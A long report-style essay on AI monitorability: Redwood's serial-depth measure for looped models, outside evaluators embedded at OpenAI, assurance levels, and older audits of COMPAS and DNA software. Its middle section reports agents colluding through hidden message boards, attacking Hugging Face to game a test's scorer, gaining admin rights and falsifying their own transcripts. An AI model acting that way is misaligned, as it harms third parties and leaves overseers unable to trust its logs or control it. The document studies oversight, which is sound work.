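Most of the steps in the formula come from additions. In a model with 60 layers, a hidden size of 8,192 and a context of 131,072 tokens, the longest path through one layer includes three sums over the hidden size, at 13 steps each. It also includes one sum inside an attention head, which typically handles 128 numbers (7 steps); one over the MLP's neurons, which typically number four times the hidden size (15 steps); and one over the context (17 steps). Smaller operations add about 8 steps. The total is about 39 + 7 + 15 + 17 + 8 = 86 steps per layer, or 5,160 for the model.

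| Design | Calculation | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| 60 layers, run once | 60 × 86 | 5,160 |
| The same with double the hidden size | 60 × 90 | 5,400 |
| The original 60 layers, run twice | 2 × 5,160 | 10,320 |
| The original 60 layers, with 1,000 latent reasoning steps | 1,000 × 5,160 | 5,160,000 |

In latent reasoning, shown in the last row, the model feeds its final hidden state back in as its next input instead of a written token, as Meta's experimental COCONUT does. A thousand such steps form a single serial computation that produces no readable text until it ends.

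The formula is rough but seems to work. For Gemma 3 1B, with 26 layers, a hidden size of 1,152 and a context of 32,768, it gives 26 × 76 = 1,976, about 1% above the 1,954 that Redwood worked out in detail.

Redwood reports that no open model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000, and it would be surprised if any closed one had more than twice that. The latent-reasoning design in the table is about 300 times over the 17,000 ceiling, so its depth clearly distinguishes it from today's models. The version with two loops is well under the ceiling, and even three loops would give only 15,480, so depth can't be used to tell a modestly looped model from an ordinary deep one.

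Pachocki's factor of two is similarly hard to interpret. Redwood estimates from the growth of open models that depth would increase by about 22% a year, doubling every three to four years, if training compute kept growing at its historical rate. Astra came out three and a half years after GPT-4, so ordinary growth would have made it about twice as deep as GPT-4 whether or not it used loops.

But open models have actually deepened less than that since GPT-4, and Redwood finds it plausible that OpenAI's models just before Astra were somewhat shallower than GPT-4. If those models had two thirds of GPT-4's depth and Astra has twice GPT-4's depth, Astra is three times as deep as its immediate predecessors, and Pachocki's statement is still true.

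### Flaws in the measure

Redwood admits that its measure misjudges some models, and it considers the high score of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open Chinese model, a flaw in the definition. The model runs two normalisation routines in each of its 61 layers, and each routine adds 100 steps, which adds 12,200 to the model's depth. But each routine works on only 16 numbers and has no learned weights, so it can't hide any reasoning.

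Kimi-K3 is a harder case because the depth measure counts every step equally, however little computation happens in it. The model uses a form of attention that carries a hidden state along the text, which raises its depth. Redwood thinks this makes it somewhat more worrying than a normal transformer, but probably less worrying than if it had reached the same depth by stacking layers.

The measure can also miss real losses of oversight. If deeply recurrent models communicated with each other through hidden states instead of text, their depth might hardly change, even though a whole swarm of agents would have become unreadable. Gibberish from ordinary training counts as readable, so a company could also report an unchanged depth while its monitors lost the ability to follow what the model wrote. Depth limits how much a model can work out silently, but it doesn't measure how honest or legible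 the written reasoning is. OpenAI's controllability results for Astra concern the written reasoning.

### How much a factor of two matters

Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher, consulted experts in circuit complexity and relayed their view that limiting a circuit's depth achieves little unless the limit is very low. He argued that if a model does hundreds of layers of work between tokens, its occasional tokens are only "a fake bound". Fabien Roger had earlier proposed a much looser limit, under which a model counted as reasoning mainly in text if no hidden chain exceeded 100,000 serial operations. He estimated that a pass through GPT-3 took about 400, so GPT-3 could have looped 250 times without exceeding the limit. These thresholds don't carry over to Redwood's scale, because Redwood's formula gives about 8,000 rather than 400 for GPT-3's published dimensions (96 layers, a hidden size of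 12,288 and a context of 2,048).

The measurements are limited. The essay on Astra cites a study of open models in which 1.3 times as many layers doubled the length of task a model could complete without written reasoning. At that rate, twice as many layers would make the tasks about six times as long. The essay's author, who worked on the study, warns that it had several confounders and expects loops to help less than new layers. By contrast, Joey Yudelson roughly estimated that a model would need six to eight times as many layers to double its ability to evade monitors in SHADE-Arena, a test of covert sabotage. Solving a puzzle silently and deceiving a monitor are different skills, so both figures could be about right.

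Ryan Greenblatt, another safety researcher, objected that Pachocki had described only Astra as currently configured. If the number of loops can be adjusted, OpenAI could deploy a version with few loops today and increase the number later under competitive pressure. Greenblatt wanted to know whether a small amount of fine-tuning would let Astra make good use of more loops. The published research is inconclusive. Geiping and colleagues' model can use 64 loops, but Loopie, the largest looped model in the essay's survey of the literature, uses two. (The author had an AI model write that survey and hadn't read most of the papers.) Other critics worried less about Astra than about what might follow. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Pachocki that even if OpenAI went no further, others might.

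### Checking a depth without seeing the design

Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) asks companies to publish the rough distribution of depths across all their near-frontier models, including internal prototypes, and to have outsiders verify it. Redwood says the outsiders wouldn't have to see any architecture. Interviews with employees, combined with a way for employees to report falsehoods to the outside body, "could be sufficient".

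Redwood reports no test of this method, but the worked example helps show where it should work. Suppose a company reports a depth of 5,160 for a model that runs its 60 layers twice. The engineers who designed the model, those who run it on servers and those who budget its computing time would probably all know about the second pass. An interviewer could ask each of them separately how many times a token goes through the layers, and one honest answer would expose the lie. Interviews should also reveal whether the model feeds hidden states back in place of tokens.

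Interviews should work much less well for the number itself. Suppose everyone is honest but the company has left out a routine like DeepSeek's, or has used more shortcuts in its circuit than Redwood would. Employees would have nothing to report, and the interviewer couldn't redo the calculation without the number of layers and their dimensions, which are the architecture. As a partial remedy, Redwood proposes that companies publish their method and also apply it to open models, so that outsiders can check the method on designs they can see. Outsiders would still have to rely on testimony for what the company feeds into that method for its own model.

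Some answers also involve judgement, and two engineers could disagree in good faith about whether a training method had turned the model's tokens into a code for something else. If only a small team has heard of a prototype, other employees can't report that it is missing from the list. The interviewer also has to know what to ask about. To deal with Greenblatt's dial, the interviewer would have to ask about every loop count the company has tried, not just the one customers get.

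The whistleblowing half of the plan depends on employees feeling safe. The Turkish site Webtekno's *İşten Çıkarılan 3 OpenAI Araştırmacısından Kritik Çağrı* reports that OpenAI dismissed three researchers, saying they had broken company policy and shared sensitive information with an outside AI safety organisation. Two of them had publicly backed Pachocki's statement about Astra's depth. OpenAI denies that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns, and a single second-hand account is not enough to establish who is right. Still, employees who read this news would want the company's written permission before discussing architecture with a verifier. California's whistleblower protections might not help them, since understating a model's depth may not count as a substantial danger to the public.

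Interviews could let several people separately confirm a company's attestation, which would be a real improvement for questions such as whether the model loops. To establish an exact depth, someone the public trusts would have to see the design or watch the company run the calculation.

### Testing what a model can do in silence

Redwood also suggests measuring silent reasoning directly, by comparing a model's score when it must answer without a chain of thought with its score when it can write one. For both scores, Redwood proposes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. Suppose that earlier models gained four points without a chain of thought for every ten they gained overall. A new model that gained nine points without a chain of thought and ten overall would be unusually good at reasoning that nobody can read, whatever its architecture.

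This doesn't require secret details of the architecture, and it measures something closer to what people worry about. It would also have answered one of Greenblatt's questions, whether Astra was an above-trend jump in opaque reasoning.

A model that fails to answer without writing out its reasoning may lack the ability, or it may be underperforming, deliberately or not. Fine-tuning can bring out a hidden ability, but heavy fine-tuning may teach the model a new one. Redwood knows of no standard way to distinguish these two effects. The test also requires the model to exist already, whereas a company can calculate depth from the planned architecture.

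Ordinary customers couldn't run the test reliably on Astra. Raschka points out that OpenAI has hidden most of its models' reasoning from users since its first reasoning model, o1. A customer who sees only the answer can't be sure that the model didn't reason in hidden text first. The tester would need access to the raw chain of thought or a mode that reliably switches it off, and ideally the ability to fine-tune the model, so the test requires an evaluator with grey-box access.

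### Reading the hidden steps

Silent reasoning would matter less if researchers could reliably translate hidden states into words. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether the vectors in latent reasoning might be readable with the logit lens, but they assume in their calculations that these vectors are not.

The most encouraging evidence comes from DiffusionGemma, an open Google model that drafts and revises many tokens at once and carries hidden vectors from one revision to the next. This gives it a high depth by Redwood's count. Yet Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) that they can often work out what those vectors encode. Redwood welcomes the work but doubts that such methods can fully replace a written chain of thought. It also predicts, but has not shown, that they will become less effective as models grow.

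A fluent translation of a model's activations can also mislead. Natural language autoencoders are retrained copies of a model that describe its activations in words, and researchers check them partly by rebuilding the activations from the description. Redwood imagines a developer who inserts such a translator between every two passes of a model, so that all the hidden reasoning goes through paragraphs of English. If the paragraphs are long enough to rebuild the activations almost perfectly, the model can think exactly as it did before, and the English may only be encoding numbers. Redwood's definition therefore does not count that text as readable.

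Financial Express reports that OpenAI is investigating activation monitoring, but an outside auditor would need both the model's activations and the layout of its layers to try this on Astra.

### What OpenAI published instead

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI released some of its internal training results. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that developers should compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI reports its logarithm, which is the average surprise per token:

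log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ log p(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens),

where N is the number of tokens and p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better.

The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) gives the main figures as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model with which OpenAI began solving open mathematics problems. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability of the correct next token rose from about 37% to 40% and then 47%. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.7. He proposes that developers agree not to cross certain limits until they have better ways to monitor models, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring.

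Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thanked OpenAI in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) for publishing figures that help its competitors. However, outsiders can't reproduce the figures because the test text comes from OpenAI's private codebase. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief objected that different laboratories' scores aren't directly comparable. Pachocki concedes this himself, and Mint's *Explained* lists it among the weaknesses in his post, along with the fact that chain-of-thought reasoning makes models far more capable without lowering their perplexity.

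Perplexity doesn't reveal depth either, because a developer can lower it to the same score with more data, more layers, wider layers or extra loops. The only public figure for Astra's depth still appears to be Pachocki's factor of two.

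## What happened when outside evaluators worked inside developers

Embedded evaluators had worked on OpenAI's premises before the dispute over Astra's depth began. These are outside assessors who spend a period inside a developer with more access than customers have. Their best-documented job was investigating the July attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The investigators published an account of what they asked for, what they received and what OpenAI removed.

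### Six days on the Hugging Face attack

In early July 2026, OpenAI set tens of thousands of AI agents to work on ExploitGym, a test of whether they can break into a program through one particular flaw. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone. But many of the tasks were impossible, and agents stuck on them found they could leave messages for one another in a shared store of software packages. Hundreds of them later attacked Hugging Face.

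The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000.

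The two sides agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they collaborated, and whether the test itself contributed to the behaviour. OpenAI asked for the last one. Everything else was out of scope, including how training had produced the behaviour, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, and how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked.

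OpenAI also chose the dates the investigation covered, 26 June to 13 July. That period excluded most of the history of its agents' unauthorised message boards, which had appeared in training since May, and a break-in to OpenAI's own systems that continued after 13 July. California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports. The investigators can't confirm or refute that claim because they had agreed not to look for a pattern.

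OpenAI gave the team a copy of the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents, with their raw chains of thought. The team also spoke at some length with nine OpenAI researchers. It couldn't search OpenAI's systems directly and had to request each dataset. It also couldn't query the main model in the attack, which OpenAI called a "highly-persistent internal model", or HPIM. OpenAI said that it had deactivated and encrypted HPIM after the attack, and that its own researchers couldn't use the model either.

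According to The Decoder, METR had recently said that a thorough investigation of this kind would require, among other things, running every model involved, reading complete transcripts, interviewing staff and searching the training data for similar behaviour. At OpenAI, the team had the interviews and most of the transcripts, but it had no access to HPIM or its training data. It could reconstruct what the agents had done, but it couldn't rerun HPIM under changed conditions to find out what had caused their behaviour.

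The team found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the attackers were copies of HPIM, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. The attackers seem to have targeted Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. The agents could already generate the secret codes that counted as correct answers, but they assumed in their reasoning that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject a code they had obtained the wrong way. As far as the team could tell, OpenAI had never included that check.

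Auditors tend to treat logs as firm evidence, but some of the agents under investigation also falsified theirs. In about 7% of the transcripts, the team found that an agent had tampered with a command or its output, so that the transcript showed something that hadn't happened. These were small, obvious experiments, and the team couldn't rule out subtler ones.

### How the team measured what was missing

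An auditor who receives files from a company needs a way to tell whether any relevant ones are missing. The team could check because it had two records of the same events, the message board and the agents' transcripts. An agent had written each message on the board, so if the team picked messages at random and couldn't find the matching agents among its transcripts, then transcripts were missing.

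By the second visit the team had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. A random sample of messages included 15 about the Hugging Face attack, and the team found the writers of only three. OpenAI searched more carefully and found six. It then repeated the exercise on a sample of about 300 and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity. In its draft report, the team warned that it might be missing important events, and OpenAI invited the team back to study a larger set of transcripts.

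For the third visit, OpenAI searched for every transcript that mentioned the message board's location and found 1,196. This time the team traced 99 of 100 random messages to an agent in its data, 93 of them to the exact command. METR concludes that these agents were responsible for "well over 95%" of the board's relevant activity. That is slightly stronger than the sample alone supports, because with one miss in 100, the missing share could be as high as about 4.7% at 95% confidence. The sample is still a far better basis for an audit than the company's word that the files are complete.

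The check works only if at least one of the records is sound, and both came from OpenAI. Withholding an agent's transcript would leave messages on the board with no identifiable author, but if someone had also removed those messages, the check would have found nothing wrong. By the time OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, its agents had gained administrator rights over the system that stored it. The team saw agents try to delete messages and fail, and thought it unlikely that the record had changed much.

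### Using AI agents to read the evidence

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far more than three people could read in six days, so the team gave most of the reading to AI agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol. The team ran twelve searches across all the transcripts, each for one kind of behaviour, such as deceiving humans or tampering with records. They had Sol explain what was happening in each passage it flagged and rate the passage's importance from 1 to 5. Other agents summarised the results in well over a thousand pages, and the investigators read selected passages themselves.

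The agents made serious mistakes. One overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code to a private Hugging Face project under an innocent-looking description, and Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. An early search for deception missed the falsified commands. The team found them in follow-up work and then added a separate search for them.

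Sol was also one of the models under investigation. METR acknowledges it can't rule out that Sol lied in some of its analysis, and isn't confident it would have noticed. It would have been useful to have another company's model read the raw transcripts too, but OpenAI would have had to let a rival's system process them.

The order of events is better established than the agents' motives, partly because it depends less on Sol's judgement. The team estimated when individual actions happened from clues in the transcripts, then tested the method on about 139,000 actions whose times it already knew. The median error was 12 seconds. OpenAI also supplied the true times of 20 actions, and the estimates were close. The team had no comparable test for motives, and for those it relied heavily on passages that Sol had chosen and explained.

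### What OpenAI could remove

The investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. In return, the investigators could state at the top of their report whether OpenAI had removed anything important to the conclusions. The report states that OpenAI removed nothing important, except where the text notes it.

Some of the redactions are visible. The private version quoted more than 100 passages of raw chain of thought. OpenAI let the team publish 30 of them, so others appear as paraphrases. OpenAI also had part of some agents' names removed to protect its intellectual property, and it redacted context about how it had trained and used HPIM. The seven questions did not cover HPIM's architecture, but a reader might have hoped to learn something about it from the redacted context.

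METR's staff knew that a damaging report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after the next incident. They write that this influenced some of their decisions about drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions.

Evaluators at OpenAI did not always have the right to announce redactions, even that summer. From 21 July to 11 August, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood tested OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. They could see internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff, but OpenAI's employees accompanied them and their devices never left the building. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found several vulnerabilities, which OpenAI says it has patched in its production safeguards. The evaluators had not verified the fixes. OpenAI received 61 pages.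 The evaluators couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had removed from the broad summary given to the public.

METR's earlier evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, done through an interface rather than on site, had even tighter terms. METR (2026) notes that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the post before publication. In the monitoring pilot, the two researchers had deep access, but the public learned very little. An evaluator's control over what the public reads depends on the contract, so working inside the company doesn't by itself increase it.

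### September's promise and November's terms

Anthropic pledged to admit embedded evaluators, and its arrangement is with the consulting company Accenture and the AI company Faculty. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then made the same pledge for his company on 12 September, promising "employee-like access". Critics now judge OpenAI's programme by that standard.

In October, METR published its own proposal for a broad survey of misbehaviour to assess the alignment of a company's models, meaning whether they act as their developers intend. According to Mother Jones, METR would ideally have access to code and infrastructure "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have". That would include the company's simulation tools and the code for training models.

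OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November and linked the agreements to its commitments under the White House Accord. The table combines terms from ITPro, Mother Jones and Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, which quotes the announcements at length.

| Assessor | Size or length | Subject | What it may see | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people for four months | Whether models could secretly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would notice | Selected models and training checkpoints, relevant code and data, monitoring records, approved staff | Two reports, after redactions |
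| METR | First of two planned assessments | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, transcripts from training and tests, monitoring records | Findings, after redactions |
| Transluce, a research laboratory | Six weeks, with about eight more intended in early 2027 | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Selected models, the tests and their results, safety documents, approved researchers | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
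| Goodfire | A team of interpretability researchers | What happens inside models during training | Model internals, through Goodfire's own software | Some findings; the main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

As of early December 2026, the public could judge the terms of these engagements but not yet their results. The shortest could hardly finish before the last days of December, and Apollo's will run until at least March 2027.

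OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the agreed scope is "less expansive" than what METR had proposed. METR may set its own priorities and design its own experiments within the chosen training run, but it wouldn't examine smaller runs, even if the worst behaviour occurred in one of them.

None of the four agreements calls for assessing architecture. METR will study behaviour and Transluce will study tests, neither of which requires a description of the layers. Apollo might come across the design in the code it receives. However, UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI may withhold information to protect intellectual property, for security reasons or because providing it isn't technically feasible, but not merely because it is unfavourable. An unusual architecture would easily qualify as intellectual property.

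Goodfire is the most likely of the four to learn how a model is built, because it is hard to analyse activations without knowing which layers they come from and in what order those layers run. If the work goes ahead as described, it would also give an outside organisation the kind of white-box access to a closed model that Charnock and colleagues could not find anywhere in January. But Goodfire's role is the least like an auditor's, because its job is largely to help OpenAI debug its models. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

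### What Apollo may repeat

Apollo can publish what an OpenAI employee tells its team only if OpenAI confirms it in a formal attestation or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

If an engineer told Apollo that a model runs a block of its layers twice, Apollo could ask OpenAI to attest to this, but it would then be publishing the company's statement rather than the engineer's. Apollo could also look for proof in the code that runs the model, if it had that code. Querying the model wouldn't help, because a looped model can give exactly the same answers as an unlooped one. Without an attestation or proof, Apollo could report only that it had asked for an attestation and OpenAI had declined. Even a proven finding could be redacted if OpenAI considered it confidential.

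There are reasonable arguments for this rule. Engineers sometimes misremember, and few would speak freely if a casual remark might appear in a public report. A false attestation is also more serious than one person's mistake, because an attestation commits the company. Apollo can still use what it hears to decide where to look.

The rule works badly when employees contradict the company. Redwood's plan for checking a model's depth relies on interviews because one honest engineer could expose a false figure. Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI would have to confirm the engineer's account, or Apollo would have to find the same fact in documents that OpenAI had agreed to share. The right to report a refusal keeps the rule from giving OpenAI a complete veto. If OpenAI declined to attest that each layer runs once, readers who learned of the refusal would reasonably become suspicious.

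OpenAI also decides which employees Apollo may speak to, although Apollo can suggest names. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the assessors must inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them. This would make it hard for an employee to warn Apollo about something in confidence.

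### The argument over "employee-like access"

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees. The terms for Apollo and Transluce mention conversations with researchers, while OpenAI lists only models and records for METR. Von Arx also objected that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. Staff interviews and internal messages help assessors discover things they hadn't thought to ask about, which a list of agreed documents can't do.

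Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, calls METR's assignment extremely narrow, but he considers the four agreements reasonable collaborations if they lead to better ones. Mowshowitz is glad that OpenAI chose credible partners when nobody had forced it to, but he thinks their access is nothing like an employee's. His main objection is that none of the assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. More access wouldn't fix that if their assignments stayed the same.

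Mother Jones reports that OpenAI can in many cases approve the individual members of an assessor's team. The magazine discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the terms that give OpenAI control over staffing and scope are published.

OpenAI replies that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. In a statement to NPR carried by Boise State Public Radio, the company also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list, and that there is a process for obtaining official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, described the access as deep and said it covers some of the company's most sensitive tools and models. That may well be true of the systems each assessor studies, but assessors can't walk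 over to another team and ask a question, as an employee with similar access to one project could.

The sharpest criticism comes from three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed. According to Mowshowitz, all three had been closely involved with METR's Hugging Face investigation. One, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for two of the outside investigators. He wrote that embedded auditing works only if auditors get employee-level access "as opposed to being hired to do a specific job", and accused OpenAI of quietly abandoning Altman's promise. Another, Mikita Balesni, said that during his last week he watched outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why the auditors had to negotiate after Altman's public commitment, and says nobody had a good answer.

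The reasons for the dismissals remain in dispute. OpenAI says it dismissed the three for sharing sensitive information with an outside safety organisation. They had worked on projects that required sharing some information with outsiders, so the disagreement may be about what they were allowed to share. No public documents settle the question.

### How to state a conclusion when evidence is missing

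Financial auditors have long had to report on companies that didn't show them everything. They give two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, an auditor gathers enough evidence to state that the accounts are right in all important respects. Limited assurance takes less work, and the auditor reports only finding nothing to suggest the accounts were wrong. If some evidence is unavailable, the auditor declares a scope limitation. The auditor can still approve the rest of the accounts and name the exception if the gap affects only one part, but declines to give an opinion if it could affect everything.

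OpenAI said that it had fixed a weakness in the safeguards of its model GPT-5.5 and that its own tests confirmed the fix. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute was unable to run proper tests on the final version. The institute could describe what it had tested earlier, but the public had only OpenAI's own claim about the safeguards that customers received.

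Brundage and colleagues adapt these ideas into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The table gives their example conclusions in shortened form.

| Level | Length and evidence | Example of a conclusion | What the auditor can't rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; interface access to several versions, written statements from the company | In three weeks of testing, we found no evidence that the system reliably helps with novel cyberattacks | Any deliberate concealment; differences between documents and practice |
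| AAL-2, moderate | Months; grey-box access, samples of logs, decision records, interviews across departments | We reproduced the company's tests and confirmed that it followed its release rules for this model | Hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Years; white-box access to all models and authority to examine anything | No undisclosed training run exceeded the agreed size | Deception that compromises the monitoring equipment |
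| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams, inspections at short notice, checks on hardware | The company kept to agreed restrictions, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion |

In January 2026, the authors thought only AAL-1 was achievable immediately and expected AAL-2 to be feasible by mid-year. They very roughly estimated that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. The Hugging Face team used about $400,000 worth of computing in six days, excluding salaries, so investigations of large groups of agents may cost more than that.

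The engagements at OpenAI don't match any single level. The Hugging Face investigation was shorter than a typical AAL-1 audit but used AAL-2 evidence, such as internal records of an incident. Apollo's four months come closest to AAL-2 in length and technical access. But AAL-2 also involves interviews in several departments and a review of how the company makes decisions. Its example conclusion is that the company followed its own release rules, and Mowshowitz finds that conclusion missing from all four agreements.

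The attack also illustrates what Brundage and colleagues call portfolio blindness, the error of judging a company by its most visible model. METR published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June, less than two weeks before the attack. About 95% of the attackers ran on HPIM, a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release. Readers couldn't have learned what HPIM would do from even an accurate evaluation of Sol.

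The level of assurance affects what an auditor can honestly write about architecture. Suppose a company states that its model runs each of its layers once. An AAL-1 auditor could honestly write only that the company states this and that the auditor had no means of checking. Adding that tests found nothing to contradict the claim would be worthless, because no answer from the model could have contradicted it. An AAL-2 auditor who had read the relevant code could write that the code for this checkpoint runs each layer once. The auditor would also have to establish that customers get the same checkpoint, a check that Brundage and colleagues include at AAL-2.

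Apollo will face a version of this problem when it assesses whether OpenAI would detect a model's reasoning about subversion. It can measure how often monitors catch such reasoning in the models it receives. If OpenAI withholds the models' design, Apollo would have to limit its conclusion to those models as OpenAI configured them during the test. It couldn't tell whether OpenAI might later increase the number of loops and leave more of the reasoning unwritten.

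## Earlier closed systems that outsiders examined

The assessors inside OpenAI have not yet published their results, but outsiders have examined several older systems whose design only the maker knew. They include COMPAS, which scores how likely a defendant is to commit another crime, and programs that match DNA, both of which American courts have relied on. They also include the engine software that controlled how much Volkswagen's diesel cars polluted. The outsiders had different evidence in each case.

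| System | Outputs | Code | Maker's documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Scores and later arrests of thousands of defendants | None | Some of the factors, without the calculations |
| Forensic Statistical Tool | Results from validation samples and criminal cases | Shown to a defence expert, later public | Published method and validation records |
| TrueAllele | 36 validation studies | A court ordered access for one defendant | The same order covered bug reports and change logs |
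| Volkswagen diesels | Emissions in the laboratory and on the road | Firmware from repair and tuning websites | Technical sheets that had leaked to car tuners |

### COMPAS and the secret formula

COMPAS calculates its scores from 137 questions, which defendants answer or officials fill in from criminal records. The maker, Northpointe, kept the formula secret, so the news organisation ProPublica compared the predictions for more than 10,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their records over the next two years (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016, *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*).

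Privacy International's *ProPublica analysis finds bias in COMPAS criminal justice risk scoring system* reports that 61% of the people COMPAS predicted would reoffend were arrested again within two years. For violent crime, the figure was only 20%. COMPAS was wrong about equally often for black and white defendants, but it wrongly labelled black defendants as likely reoffenders at twice the rate of white defendants. White defendants more often got a low score and then reoffended.

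Northpointe rejected the analysis. According to ProPublica's *Machine Bias*, the company disclosed that its formula included education and whether the defendant had a job, but called the specific calculations proprietary.

Part of this dispute would have remained even if Northpointe had published everything. Suppose a score labels 500 of 1,000 people in one group as high risk and 250 of 1,000 in another, and 60% of those labelled in each group go on to reoffend. The label is then equally reliable for both groups. But if 500 people in the first group reoffend overall and only 300 in the second, the score has wrongly labelled 200 of the 500 people who did not reoffend in the first group (40%) and 100 of the 700 in the second (14%). Whether such a score is fair depends on which comparison matters more, and knowing the formula would not settle that.

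Knowing the COMPAS formula would have helped explain why black defendants got higher scores. ProPublica took age into account, but assumed that each extra year changed the score by the same amount. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, tried to reconstruct part of the formula from public data and found that it didn't seem to work that way, although its creator had said otherwise.

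Suppose a formula ignores race and adds 8 points at age 20, 3 at age 40 and 2 at age 60. The best straight line through those three points gives about 7.3, 4.3 and 1.3, so it is too low for a 20-year-old and too high for a 40-year-old. If one racial group has more 20-year-olds and the other has more 40-year-olds, an analyst who uses this line to adjust for age may attribute the remaining difference in scores to race.

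Rudin and colleagues estimated the curved effect of age on COMPAS scores, subtracted it, and concluded that COMPAS does not necessarily depend on race. They also found that a model using only age was as "unfair" as COMPAS by ProPublica's definition. But the age curve is a hypothesis, which Northpointe could have confirmed or refuted by disclosing one part of its formula. The 2020 version of the paper, *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, adds that COMPAS scores may often contain calculation errors. However, when a score doesn't fit the reconstruction, outsiders can't easily tell whether somebody miscalculated the score or the reconstruction is wrong.

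Mistakes in ProPublica's own work were easier to find because it had shared its data. Barenstein (2019) reports an important error in how ProPublica put together the datasets for its two-year analysis, in *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited*.

A Wisconsin judge sent Eric Loomis to prison after seeing his high COMPAS scores. Loomis argued that using the scores violated due process because the method was proprietary, so he couldn't challenge its scientific validity. All seven justices of the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the use of COMPAS, subject to "limitations and cautions", according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016). One caution, as the legal technology company CloudNine describes it, is that sentencing judges must be told that the maker has refused to disclose how it weighs the factors, but the ruling gave Loomis no way to check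 the formula himself. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, concurring in *State v. Eric L. Loomis*, wanted judges who consider such scores to put a meaningful process of reasoning on the record.

### A function missing from the published method

Later events can confirm or refute COMPAS's predictions. DNA software is harder to check because it calculates a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the DNA evidence if the suspect contributed to a sample, divided by its probability if an unrelated person did. A laboratory can mix DNA from known people and see whether the program gives higher ratios for those who contributed than for those who did not. But while a laboratory can check a breathalyser against a blood test, it has no true ratio to compare with the program's answer, so it cannot look up whether a reported ratio of a million should have been ten thousand.

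New York City's medical examiner developed one such program, the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST), in 2010 and used it in more than 1,300 criminal cases. For over five years, defence teams failed to get their experts access to the code. A federal judge then let a subpoena for the code stand, and the systems engineer Nathaniel Adams reviewed it for the defence in 2016, under a duty to keep it confidential.

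The review found that FST left certain DNA locations out of its calculation without telling the user. The defence lawyers' association NACDL (2018) printed the relevant lines of code, which remove a row of a table when a sum of frequencies exceeds 0.97. Leaving out a location can change the result greatly, because such programs multiply the ratios for separate locations. If three locations give ratios of 10, 20 and 0.1, the combined ratio is 20. Without the third location, whose ratio favours the suspect, it rises to 200.

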